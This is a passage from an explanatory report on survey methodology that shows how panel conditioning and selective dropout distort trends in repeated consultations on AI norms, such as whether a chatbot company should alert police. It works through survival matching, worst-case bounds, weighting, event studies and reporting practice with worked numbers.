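Halpern-Manners used two tests to check whether the 2006 and 2008 groups were alike. First, he checked whether different kinds of people had left each group, and found no significant differences in characteristics such as age, race, party and health. Second, he compared the groups on 19 questions that neither had answered before. Conditioning from an earlier answer to the same question couldn't explain a gap here, so a gap would have suggested that the groups were not alike. Only one of the 19 gaps was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce.

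A consultation could easily copy the second test by adding a few new items to each round. The items should be about AI, because groups that are alike in other respects can still differ in their views on it. Most of Halpern-Manners's 19 questions were about people's jobs, so they give little evidence of whether the groups had similar attitudes.

### Temporary reasons for staying

Okubo shows that survival matching can fail even if the same kinds of people leave after every round. This is because fresh participants decide whether to return after the interview used in the comparison, while returning participants made that decision one round earlier.

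A participant who has just read an alarming story about a chatbot may be more likely than usual to want the police alerted, and also more willing to take part again. If so, people like her will be over-represented among the fresh participants who return, and the 46% will include some temporary support. The returning participants' second-round answers don't have this excess, because whatever they felt at the first interview has passed.

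If the temporary excess is one point, u is 45% and conditioning is 7 points, but survival matching gives an estimate of 6 points. The entry-round correction also gives 6, because the stayers' first-round figure of 42% contains the same kind of excess.

Symmetric survival matching removes this error by comparing only returning participants who also answer the third round with fresh participants who answer both the third and the fourth. Everyone in the comparison has then decided to return twice, once directly after the second-round interview. Suppose 54% of the matched returning participants and 47% of the matched fresh participants agreed in the second round. The temporary excess is in both figures, so it cancels out and leaves a difference of 7 points.

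Survival matching delays the result. If returning participants have already answered k earlier rounds, the fresh participants must answer k further rounds, or k + 1 for the symmetric version. In this example, an organisation that consults yearly would wait one more year for the ordinary version and two for the symmetric one. The result would also describe only the people who stay longest. Van Landeghem's study of life satisfaction in the UK included only people who had answered all five rounds, so without any special effort it met the symmetric requirement in every year of comparison except the last.

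### What holds without an assumption about dropout

An organisation that doubts all these assumptions can still calculate the range of possible values for the conditioning effect. Das and colleagues derived the limits of this range, called worst-case bounds, in a 2007 paper and published their analysis in a journal in 2011. They distinguish the effect on the people who stayed in the panel from the effect on the whole population if everyone had answered twice.

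The range for the stayers comes from the fresh sample, which implies that 440 of the original 1,000 people would have agreed in the second round without conditioning. At one extreme, all 440 are among the 800 stayers, so u is 55% and conditioning is −3 points. At the other, all 200 leavers would have agreed, leaving 240 among the stayers, so u is 30% and conditioning is +22 points.

An estimate for the whole population depends on how the 200 people who dropped out would have answered at a second interview, which is unknown. Of the 800 who returned, 416 (52%) agreed. If none of the 200 would have agreed, the figure for all 1,000 would be 41.6%, or 2.4 points below the fresh sample. It would rise to 61.6%, or 17.6 points above the fresh sample, if all of them would have agreed. These limits are 20 points apart, which matches the 20% of the panel that dropped out.

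Both ranges include zero, so dropout alone could in principle explain the whole 8-point gap. If there was no conditioning, u is 52%, and 416 of the 440 people who would have agreed are among the stayers. Only 24 of the 200 leavers, or 12%, would have agreed. Support among the leavers would therefore have fallen by 20 points, from 32% to 12%, while support among the stayers rose by 10 points without any conditioning. That could happen, but the organisation would need a good reason to believe it.

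If the panel had lost fewer than about 15% of its members and the figures had still been 52% and 44%, both ranges would have excluded zero, although the organisation would still have had to allow for sampling error.

### The bounds in practice

Das and colleagues applied these methods to 14 questions from five questionnaires in a Dutch online panel. Their clearest result concerned a foundation that promotes pension awareness. In February 2004, 7.6% of the original sample had heard of it. A year later, 16.5% of returning participants and 11.3% of new ones had, a difference of 5.2 points before accounting for dropout. Only 11% of the panel had dropped out, so the effect on those who stayed had to be between 3.9 and 15.9 points. The lower limit was significantly above zero, so this is evidence of conditioning whatever caused people to drop out.

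For a question about the bacterium campylobacter, the naive contrast was larger, at 6.2 points, but the panel had lost 19% of its members. The bounds were 1.1 and 24.3 points, and the lower bound was not significantly different from zero. The entry-round correction gave a significant effect of 5.9 points. A third knowledge question, on cross-infection, also showed significant conditioning after the correction, but its bounds included zero.

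None of the other 11 questions, including those on attitudes, showed a significant effect. For example, the researchers asked people in November 2004, and again a month later, whether they were positive about Turkey joining the European Union. Only 2% dropped out, so the limits were close together, at 0.2 and 2.7 points. But sampling error gave the entry-round estimate of 1.8 points a margin of about 4.4 points either way. The study could therefore have missed an effect of four points, which is enough to mislead a consultation on AI.

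Correcting for dropout changed the naive contrast by less than one point in all 14 cases. This suggests the naive contrast may be good enough when a panel keeps most of its members. However, members of this Dutch panel answered a questionnaire every week, so many of the people most likely to drop out may have left before the studies began. Dropout after the first round of a new consultation will probably be more selective.

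### Sampling error

The organisation's own estimates have similar margins of error. In the example, the naive contrast is 8 points, give or take 4.6. For the entry-round correction, Okubo gives an approximate formula for the variance of the part that comes from the panel:

[Var(Y − (1 − p)E among stayers) ÷ p + (1 − p) × Var(E among leavers) + p(1 − p)g²] ÷ n

Here E is a person's answer at entry, Y is the later answer, p is the share who stayed, g is the gap between stayers and leavers at entry, and n is the size of the original sample. The variance of the fresh sample's figure has to be added.

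Suppose 85% of the stayers who agreed in the first round agreed again, and 28% of those who had not agreed at first now did. The formula then gives a corrected estimate of 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 11 points. The margin would be about 4.9 points for survival matching. For the symmetric version, it would be 5.5 points if a fifth of the participants dropped out after every round, because fewer people would remain.

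The term with g accounts for chance variation in the share of people who stay. It is tiny in this example, but it matters when stayers and leavers are very different. In an extreme case that Okubo simulated, 95% confidence intervals calculated without it contained the true value only 84% of the time. Organisations can use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They would redraw people at random from each sample, with replacement, and redo the whole calculation, repeating this several hundred times to see how much the result varies.

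These margins don't include any error from a false assumption about dropout, which a larger sample would not reduce.

### Corrections for attrition that rule out conditioning

Statisticians have well-developed ways of using refreshment samples to correct for attrition, but the standard ones assume no conditioning.

Hirano and colleagues (2001) developed the best-known approach, and Deng and colleagues extended it to panels with more rounds. With a yes-or-no item and two rounds, people fall into eight groups, depending on how they answered in the first round, how they would answer in the second, and whether they stayed. The panel and the fresh sample together provide seven of the eight pieces of information needed to calculate the size of every group. The eighth comes from assuming that each answer affects the chance of dropping out separately. This assumption fails if, for instance, people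 who changed their minds were more likely to leave than the separate effects of their two answers would predict.

Deng and colleagues tested the model on 500 simulated data sets in which dropout depended on both the first and second answers, and the model recovered the true values almost exactly. A simpler model, in which dropout depended on the first answer but not the second, was badly biased. However, earlier questions never changed anyone's later answers in these simulations.

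In the running example, the model would assume that 52% of the returning participants would have agreed even without the earlier consultations. Matching the fresh sample's 44% would then require that only 12% of the leavers would have agreed, so the model would attribute the entire naive contrast to dropout.

The model's estimate for the whole population in the second round would still be correct, because the fresh sample fixes it at 44%, but its account of who changed would be wrong. This is a serious mistake for an organisation that keeps a panel to find that out. The organisation might report that AI norms were polarising, with one part of the public moving towards police alerts and another moving sharply away, when on the entry-round estimate both groups had become 4 points more favourable.

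Research on conditioning is often weak in how it handles dropout. Okubo cites Das and colleagues' observation that such studies typically assume dropout is random, or random among people who gave the same first answers.

### Why weighting is not enough

Most organisations would probably try weighting first, giving some stayers more influence than others so that the group matched the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Deng and colleagues warn that weighting on demographic characteristics alone is unlikely to correct for attrition. If people stay because AI fascinates them, and such people answer differently from others of the same age and education, weighting will leave most of the bias from attrition.

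The organisation could also weight the stayers by their first answers, so that 40% of them had agreed in the first round instead of 42%. With the rates of repetition used above, this would lower their second-round figure from 52% to about 51%, removing about one of the 2 points of selection difference. The other point would remain if the stayers would still have been 2 points ahead, because weighting relies on the assumption that stayers and leavers who gave the same first answer would have given the same second answers on average.

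Okubo simulated how weighting and the other methods perform when the cause of dropout is known. Each simulated study began with 4,800 people and compared those who remained at the fifth interview with 960 fresh participants. Conditioning raised answers by 0.19 on average, on a scale where the standard deviation was about 1.15. The table shows each method's average error over 1,000 simulated studies. An error of −0.19 would make the estimated conditioning effect about zero.

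| Main cause of dropout | Naive contrast | Weighting on recorded traits | Entry-round correction | Survival matching | Symmetric matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A recorded trait | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An unrecorded trait, equally in every round | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An unrecorded trait, more strongly in the original sample's early rounds | −0.28 | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
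| A temporary state at the interview | −0.13 | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Both an uneven trait effect and a temporary state | −0.29 | −0.31 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

Weighting worked only when dropout was random or depended on a trait the researchers had recorded. In the other scenarios, it was about as bad as no correction. When dropout depended on an unrecorded trait, a researcher who relied on weighting would usually have concluded that there was no conditioning.

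Each of the other methods failed when its assumption was false. Both kinds of matching failed when the original sample had lost members more selectively than the fresh sample had. The entry-round correction and ordinary survival matching failed when temporary states influenced dropout. In the last row, survival matching did best only because its two errors happened to cancel.

Okubo also proves that the entry-round correction fails when a lasting trait that affects dropout comes to matter more for people's answers, while both kinds of matching still work. This could easily happen with AI norms. Interest in AI might be weakly related to opinions on police alerts in the first round but strongly related to them after a year of headlines. Matching is therefore safer when public debate has changed a lot but the consultation has been run the same way each time. The entry-round correction is more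 trustworthy when the organisation has changed the payment or questionnaire length, because different kinds of people may have dropped out after each round.

Calculating more than one estimate helps, because a clear disagreement between them means at least one assumption is false. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two methods can be wrong by the same amount. This happened with survival matching and the entry-round correction in the simulations with temporary states, where a test comparing them detected a problem in only 4% of studies, no more than chance would produce. A test comparing the two kinds of matching detected the problem in 99%.

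### Five methods in a Japanese panel

Okubo also applied the methods to the Japanese panel, comparing 2,797 original members, who were answering for the fifth time in 2011, with 963 fresh participants. Of the fresh participants, 574 answered the next four rounds, which made survival matching possible, and 540 answered the next five.

All the methods could be used on 268 measures, some of which were separate answer options from a single question. Okubo counted a difference as a finding only after adjusting for the number of tests, aiming for no more than about one in ten findings to be false. The naive contrast produced 18 findings, survival matching 16, symmetric matching 9 and the entry-round correction 29. Adjusting the entry-round correction for sex, birth year and education as well produced 22.

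Most measures therefore showed no detectable conditioning whichever method Okubo used, but for the rest, results often differed between methods. Only three measures showed a significant difference under all five methods: how people rated their own social position, whether they lived in a detached house they owned, and whether unmarried people gave anxiety about married life as a reason for staying single. For example, the entry-round correction suggested that earlier interviews had made people 4.9 percentage points more likely to report having a job. Survival matching also showed a significant difference in employment, but the naive contrast and the correction for background characteristics did not.

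A researcher who used only one method could have reached either conclusion about employment, depending on the method. Survival matching and the entry-round correction gave significantly different estimates for 15% of the measures, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For some measures, at least one of the assumptions behind the two methods must have been false.

The most consistent result concerned how people used rating scales. Across 42 rating questions, returning participants chose the ends of the scale less often than fresh participants, by 0.22 to 0.31 standard deviations depending on the method, and the neutral middle more often, by 0.19 to 0.21. Bergmann and Barth's theory predicts the opposite. If returning participants answered an AI norm item the way they answered these questions, the share who "strongly agree" could fall from round to round even though the balance between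 agreement and disagreement stayed the same.

The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of them can remove the effect of the panel's different survey mode. If people choose different points on a scale when they know an interviewer will collect the questionnaire, all five methods would count that difference as conditioning.

### Checking with facts that cannot change

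An organisation can check for selection directly by asking about facts that earlier rounds could not have changed, such as childhood circumstances. It should record these at each person's first interview, before conditioning can affect the answers.

These facts provide a check on recruitment as well as dropout. Suppose 60% of the original 1,000 people say their parents owned their home when they were 15. Apart from chance variation, 60% of the fresh participants should say the same. If 70% do, the two samples probably come from different populations, and none of the methods can be trusted. If the samples match but the figure is 64% among the 800 stayers, people whose parents owned their home were more likely to stay.

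Turning the second gap into a correction is harder because the organisation would have to know how selection on home ownership relates to selection on the AI norm item. If selection on the item were half as large as selection on home ownership, the 4-point gap would imply a selection difference of 2 points on the item, and the conditioning effect would be 6 points. Okubo shows that a set of fixed facts can identify the conditioning effect exactly when this ratio is known. In one simulation, the correct ratio removed nearly all of an error of 0.15 standard deviations, while a ratio about a quarter too small left an error of 0.04.

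An organisation will rarely know the ratio, so it should use the facts mainly as a warning. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the naive contrast, but a small gap is less informative because people who quit because they distrust technology may have had much the same childhoods as everyone else.

All members of the Japanese panel were asked about 23 circumstances of their youth, such as whether there was a piano at home and how many books the family had. Okubo used the answers in 2019 to compare people on their thirteenth interview with people of the same ages on their ninth. Half of the differences were smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations, and the average difference was not clearly different from zero. Four more rounds of dropout had apparently done little to change the panel's makeup, at least in these respects.

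Only one fact, whether the childhood home had a telephone, differed significantly after adjustment for the number of tests. Okubo suggests this may reflect when people grew up, or differences in how the questionnaires worded the question. A consultation on AI would have the same problem if it asked whether people had internet access at home as children, because the answer depends heavily on when they were born. Asking how many brothers and sisters they have would be better, as long as the organisation compares people of similar ages.

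## Adjusting the trend and reporting whether norms have moved

In the police-alert example, the panel's figure rose from 40% to 52%, while the figure among fresh participants in the second round was 44%. The organisation attributes 6 of the panel's 12 points to conditioning and 2 to dropout. It still has to decide what to publish and whether to change the AI system's rules.

### Ways of adjusting the trend

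Leaving returning participants out of the trend is the safest adjustment. Das and colleagues define the true trend as the change in the answers people would give at a first interview. The estimate here is 4 points, and it assumes that the organisation recruited both samples in the same way from the same population and that any error in first answers is about the same in both rounds. It is less precise than the panel's estimate because the two fresh samples contain different people. The margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with about 3.2 for the panel's 12-point change.

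From the second round on, the organisation could hold the mix of tenures constant, for example by giving half the total weight to people on their first interview and half to those on their second. The bias would then stay the same as long as the conditioning effects did. With groups of the present size, the change from the second round to the third would have a margin of error of at most 3.3 points. This method can't correct the change from the first round to the second, because nobody in the first round had answered before. Pooling all 1,800 people in the second round would give 47.6%, an apparent rise of 7.6 points.

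If the conditioning effect is estimated from the same fresh sample, subtracting it gains nothing from the returning participants' answers. Taking 6 points for conditioning and 2 for dropout from the panel's 12 leaves the fresh participants' 4 points, with the same margin of 4.3.

An independent estimate of the conditioning effect could help. Suppose earlier consultations on similar items suggest that one round adds 6 points, give or take 2. Support among the stayers rose 10 points, from 42% to 52%, so subtracting 6 again leaves 4, but now with a margin of about 3.8. The organisation could then report a statistically significant rise, but if conditioning actually added 8 points on this item, public support rose by only 2.

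Statistics Netherlands found that such corrections can go out of date. *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Krieg, 2015) describes its labour force survey, which interviews households five times, three months apart. Later interviews consistently found less unemployment than the first. Until June 2010 the office scaled its published figures to the level of the first interview, using a ratio calculated from the previous three years. Van den Brakel and Krieg concluded that the ratio could not have been constant, because the gap between interviews grew while unemployment fell. The office replaced it with a model in which the gap can change gradually. The model still assumes that the first interview is correct, since the true level can't be determined from the survey alone.

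Regression is another option. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* suggests that researchers concerned about conditioning could control for the number of completed rounds. In the example, a regression with one indicator for the second round and another for answering a second time would give coefficients of 4 and 8 points, respectively. The 4 is again the trend among fresh participants, and the 8 still mixes conditioning with dropout.

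Researchers often deal with dropout by adding an indicator for each person, but then this regression could not separate panel conditioning from a change in norms. Fresh participants answered only once, so they would no longer affect the result. The stayers all had their first interview in round one and their second in round two, so their answers alone can't be used to divide the 10-point rise between the two causes. Statistical software will usually drop either the round indicator or the second-interview indicator and attribute all 10 points to the one it keeps.

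An organisation without fresh participants should publish a range for the change in support. If conditioning added 0 to 8 points, and the stayers' opinions otherwise moved with everyone else's, public support rose by 2 to 10 points. If the organisation assumes nothing about the 200 people who left, the range runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 22. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

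| Adjustment | Estimated rise | Margin of error | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 3.2 | No conditioning and no selective dropout |
| Fresh participants only | 4 points | 4.3 | Both samples recruited alike |
| Constant mix of tenures | Available from round three | 3.3 at most | Conditioning stays the same size |
| Subtracting an outside estimate | 4 points | 3.8 | The estimate fits this item, and stayers moved with the public |
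| Regression on round and tenure | 4 points | 4.3 | Both samples recruited alike |
| Range, with conditioning of 0 to 8 points | 2 to 10 points | 3.2 at each end | Stayers moved with the public |

### What the organisation can conclude

The fresh participants' answers are compatible with anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about 8 points. An organiser who saw a 12-point rise in the panel cannot yet say whether the public's views have changed.

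The level of support may matter more than the trend for the rule itself. Suppose the company that runs the AI system has promised to consider police alerts once most people want them. Most people probably do not, because support among fresh participants is 44%, with a margin of about 3 points, even though the panel's 52% appears to meet the condition.

If a shift in public values is the only reason to change the rule, the company should keep the rule as it is for now. It may have other reasons, such as evidence that alerts prevent violence and seldom lead to false accusations. Those reasons do not depend on the trend, and if the company acts on them, it should not cite the 12 points as support.

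Recruiting more fresh participants for the second round would reduce the margin of error on the estimated change, but not below 3 points, because the first round sampled only 1,000 people.

A third round with 1,000 fresh participants would be more useful. If public support kept rising by 4 points a round, comparing the third round with the first would have about a 95% chance of detecting the rise. If support in the third sample was again 44%, the organisation could combine the second and third samples and compare them with the first. The margin of error on the 4-point difference would then be about 3.7 points, just small enough to rule out no change. The organisation should choose between these comparisons before it sees the results, because picking the more impressive one afterwards makes a false finding more likely.

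The third round would also give a second estimate of conditioning. If people who were new in round two return and, after a correction for dropout, also come out about 6 points above that round's newcomers, the first estimate was probably not a fluke.

### An incident between two rounds

Suppose that between the two rounds a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack, the company doesn't alert the police, and the attack takes place in the north of the country. Half of the public and half of the 800 stayers live there. Support for police alerts rises from 42% to 56% among northern stayers and from 42% to 48% among southern stayers.

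A fixed-effects regression gives each person their own baseline and each round its own general shift. The remaining difference, 14 − 6 = 8 points, is its estimate of the attack's local effect. Okubo shows that conditioning does not bias this estimate if everyone joined in the same round and conditioning is equal on average in the two regions. In each round, everyone has then been interviewed the same number of times, so the general shift absorbs all the conditioning.

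For the same reason, we can't infer public opinion from the general shift. The 6-point rise in the south could be entirely due to conditioning. This would be consistent with the fresh sample, because if opinion moved by 8 points in the north and not at all in the south, the whole public moved by 4.

The assumption of equal conditioning could easily fail. People who lived near the attack may have thought back to the questionnaire more than people elsewhere, so the first round may have changed them more. Part of the 8 points would then be due to conditioning.

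If people joined in different rounds, the regression removes all of the conditioning only if every additional interview adds the same amount. Conditioning is then the sum of a part that depends on the current round and a part that depends on when the person joined, and the regression removes both. If the second interview adds four points and the third only two, some conditioning remains. It can bias the estimated effect of the attack when exposure is related to how long people have been on the panel, for example because the organisation began recruiting later in the north.

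Indicators for each tenure can remove the remaining conditioning, although the corrected estimate may be imprecise when there have been only a few intakes. The indicators fail if exposure depends entirely on tenure. For example, if everyone reads a briefing just before their third interview, no regression can separate the briefing's effect from the conditioning that appears at that interview. Okubo warns that software may still report a number for the briefing, but that number depends on an arbitrary choice of which indicator to drop.

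### A false trend before an event

If the attack had happened after the third round of a single panel, conditioning might already have raised the published figures from 40% to 44% and then 46%. Readers would conclude that opinion had been moving before the attack, and might doubt that the attack caused any later rise.

Researchers check for this kind of earlier movement with event studies, which estimate a separate difference for each round before and after an event, relative to chosen reference rounds. But conditioning can produce false movement in these estimates too. Okubo derives the exact form of this false movement for events that occur a fixed number of interviews after people join.

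Suppose a company launches police alerts in a different country each year, and the organisation starts a panel there three rounds before the launch. Opinion is steady until the launch, which raises support by a lasting 5 points. Conditioning adds 4 points by the second interview, 6 by the third and 7 from the fourth on. If the second and third interviews are the reference rounds, the regression removes a straight line through their conditioning effects, and any departure from that line ends up in the estimates.

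| Interview | Conditioning | Straight line | True effect of launch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 (reference) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (reference) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (after launch) | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The −2 at the first interview suggests that support was rising before the launch. After the launch, the effect appears to fade from 4 points to 2, although it is a lasting 5 points.

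Adding tenure indicators would not help, because everyone at the same interview is equally far from the launch. The organisation would need an estimate of conditioning from elsewhere, such as a panel with refreshment samples. Even a rough limit is useful. If the amounts added by successive interviews never differ by more than 2 points, the false difference can be at most 2 points one round away from the reference rounds, 6 two rounds away and 12 three rounds away. A clearly larger difference before the launch would need another explanation.

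### How the comparison with fresh participants can fail

Some "fresh" participants may already have answered questions about AI in other surveys. In *Survey Professionalism*, Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2024) used web browsing records to measure how often people in three US samples took surveys. By their lowest estimates, professional survey takers made up 2% of a sample recruited through Facebook advertisements, 8% of one from YouGov and 35% of one from Lucid, which obtains participants from other suppliers. In the Lucid sample, 72% had tried to take at least one questionnaire more than once.

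Excluding earlier participants by their identifiers may not work either. Morning Consult's *Collecting Unique, High-Quality Respondents in Today's Online Sample Marketplace* describes one person who completed the same survey four times in eight days. The person entered through four panels with four different identifiers, although the researchers had asked the supplier to block repeat entries. NORC's *Professional Respondents In Nonprobability Panels* recommends using panels recruited by random sampling to reduce such problems.

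Fresh participants who have recently answered similar questions elsewhere make the gap between fresh and returning participants too small. They can also distort the trend among fresh participants. Suppose this experience raises support by 6 points among those who have it. If they made up 10% of fresh participants in round one and 40% in round two, the fresh figure would rise by 1.8 points without any change in public opinion. The organisation can look for this by asking at the end of the questionnaire whether people have taken other surveys about AI. Some who have will probably say no for fear of being excluded, so a low figure is only weak evidence that the problem is small.

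If newcomers are recruited differently from the original members, the two groups' answers can differ even without conditioning. The Austrian election panel, for example, recruited newcomers to fill underrepresented groups. That makes the whole sample more representative, but the newcomers are not comparable with the original members. Differences between the two groups in fixed facts, such as number of siblings, would be a warning sign.

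If the organisation has to change its supplier or survey method, it should run the old and new versions side by side. Statistics Netherlands did this for six months in 2010, with separate samples for the first interview. Some changes leave no time for a parallel run. When the March 2020 lockdown stopped face-to-face interviews for the Dutch survey, van den Brakel expected the change to affect the figures systematically (*Estimating monthly Labour Force Figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands*).

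An organisation can also widen the gap by sending participants a summary of the earlier results. The extra difference would still be conditioning, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of the questions alone. It would probably be concentrated on the items in the summary. Sending the summary to a random half of the participants would show how much it affects their answers.

Small samples can hide conditioning. With 200 returning and 200 fresh participants, the gap between 52% and 44% would have a margin of error of almost 10 points and would not be statistically significant. The organisation should then report that the gap could be anywhere from −2 to 18 points, rather than that it found no conditioning. To show that a gap is smaller than 2 points, it would need about 4,800 people in each group, even if the measured gap were zero.

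### What to report

US unemployment figures show why readers need the results by tenure. *Measuring labor force participation* found that, from July 2001 to February 2020, the unemployment rate averaged 6.6% among people in their first interview and 5.7% among those in their eighth.

For the police-alert item, a complete report could be this short:

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Results by tenure | Round one: 40% of 1,000 people on their first interview. Round two: 44% of 1,000 on their first and 52% of 800 on their second |
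| Retention | 80% returned. In round one, 42% of those who stayed and 32% of those who left agreed |
| Re-invitation rules | Everyone from round one received an invitation and nobody received the earlier results. The fresh sample excluded known earlier participants |
| Gap between fresh and returning participants | 8 points, margin 4.6 |
| Correction and its assumption | 6 points of conditioning, margin 4.6, if the stayers would otherwise have moved as much as the public |
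| Trend among fresh participants | 4 points, margin 4.3 |

Okubo points out that two studies can report different amounts of conditioning simply because their assumptions differ, so the organisation should state its assumption beside the estimate. With more rounds, it should also break down retention by the round in which people joined, as the Austrian panel does in a chart.

A summary for the public could be: "Among people asked for the first time, 44% supported police alerts, compared with 40% a year earlier. The difference is too small to establish that public opinion has changed."
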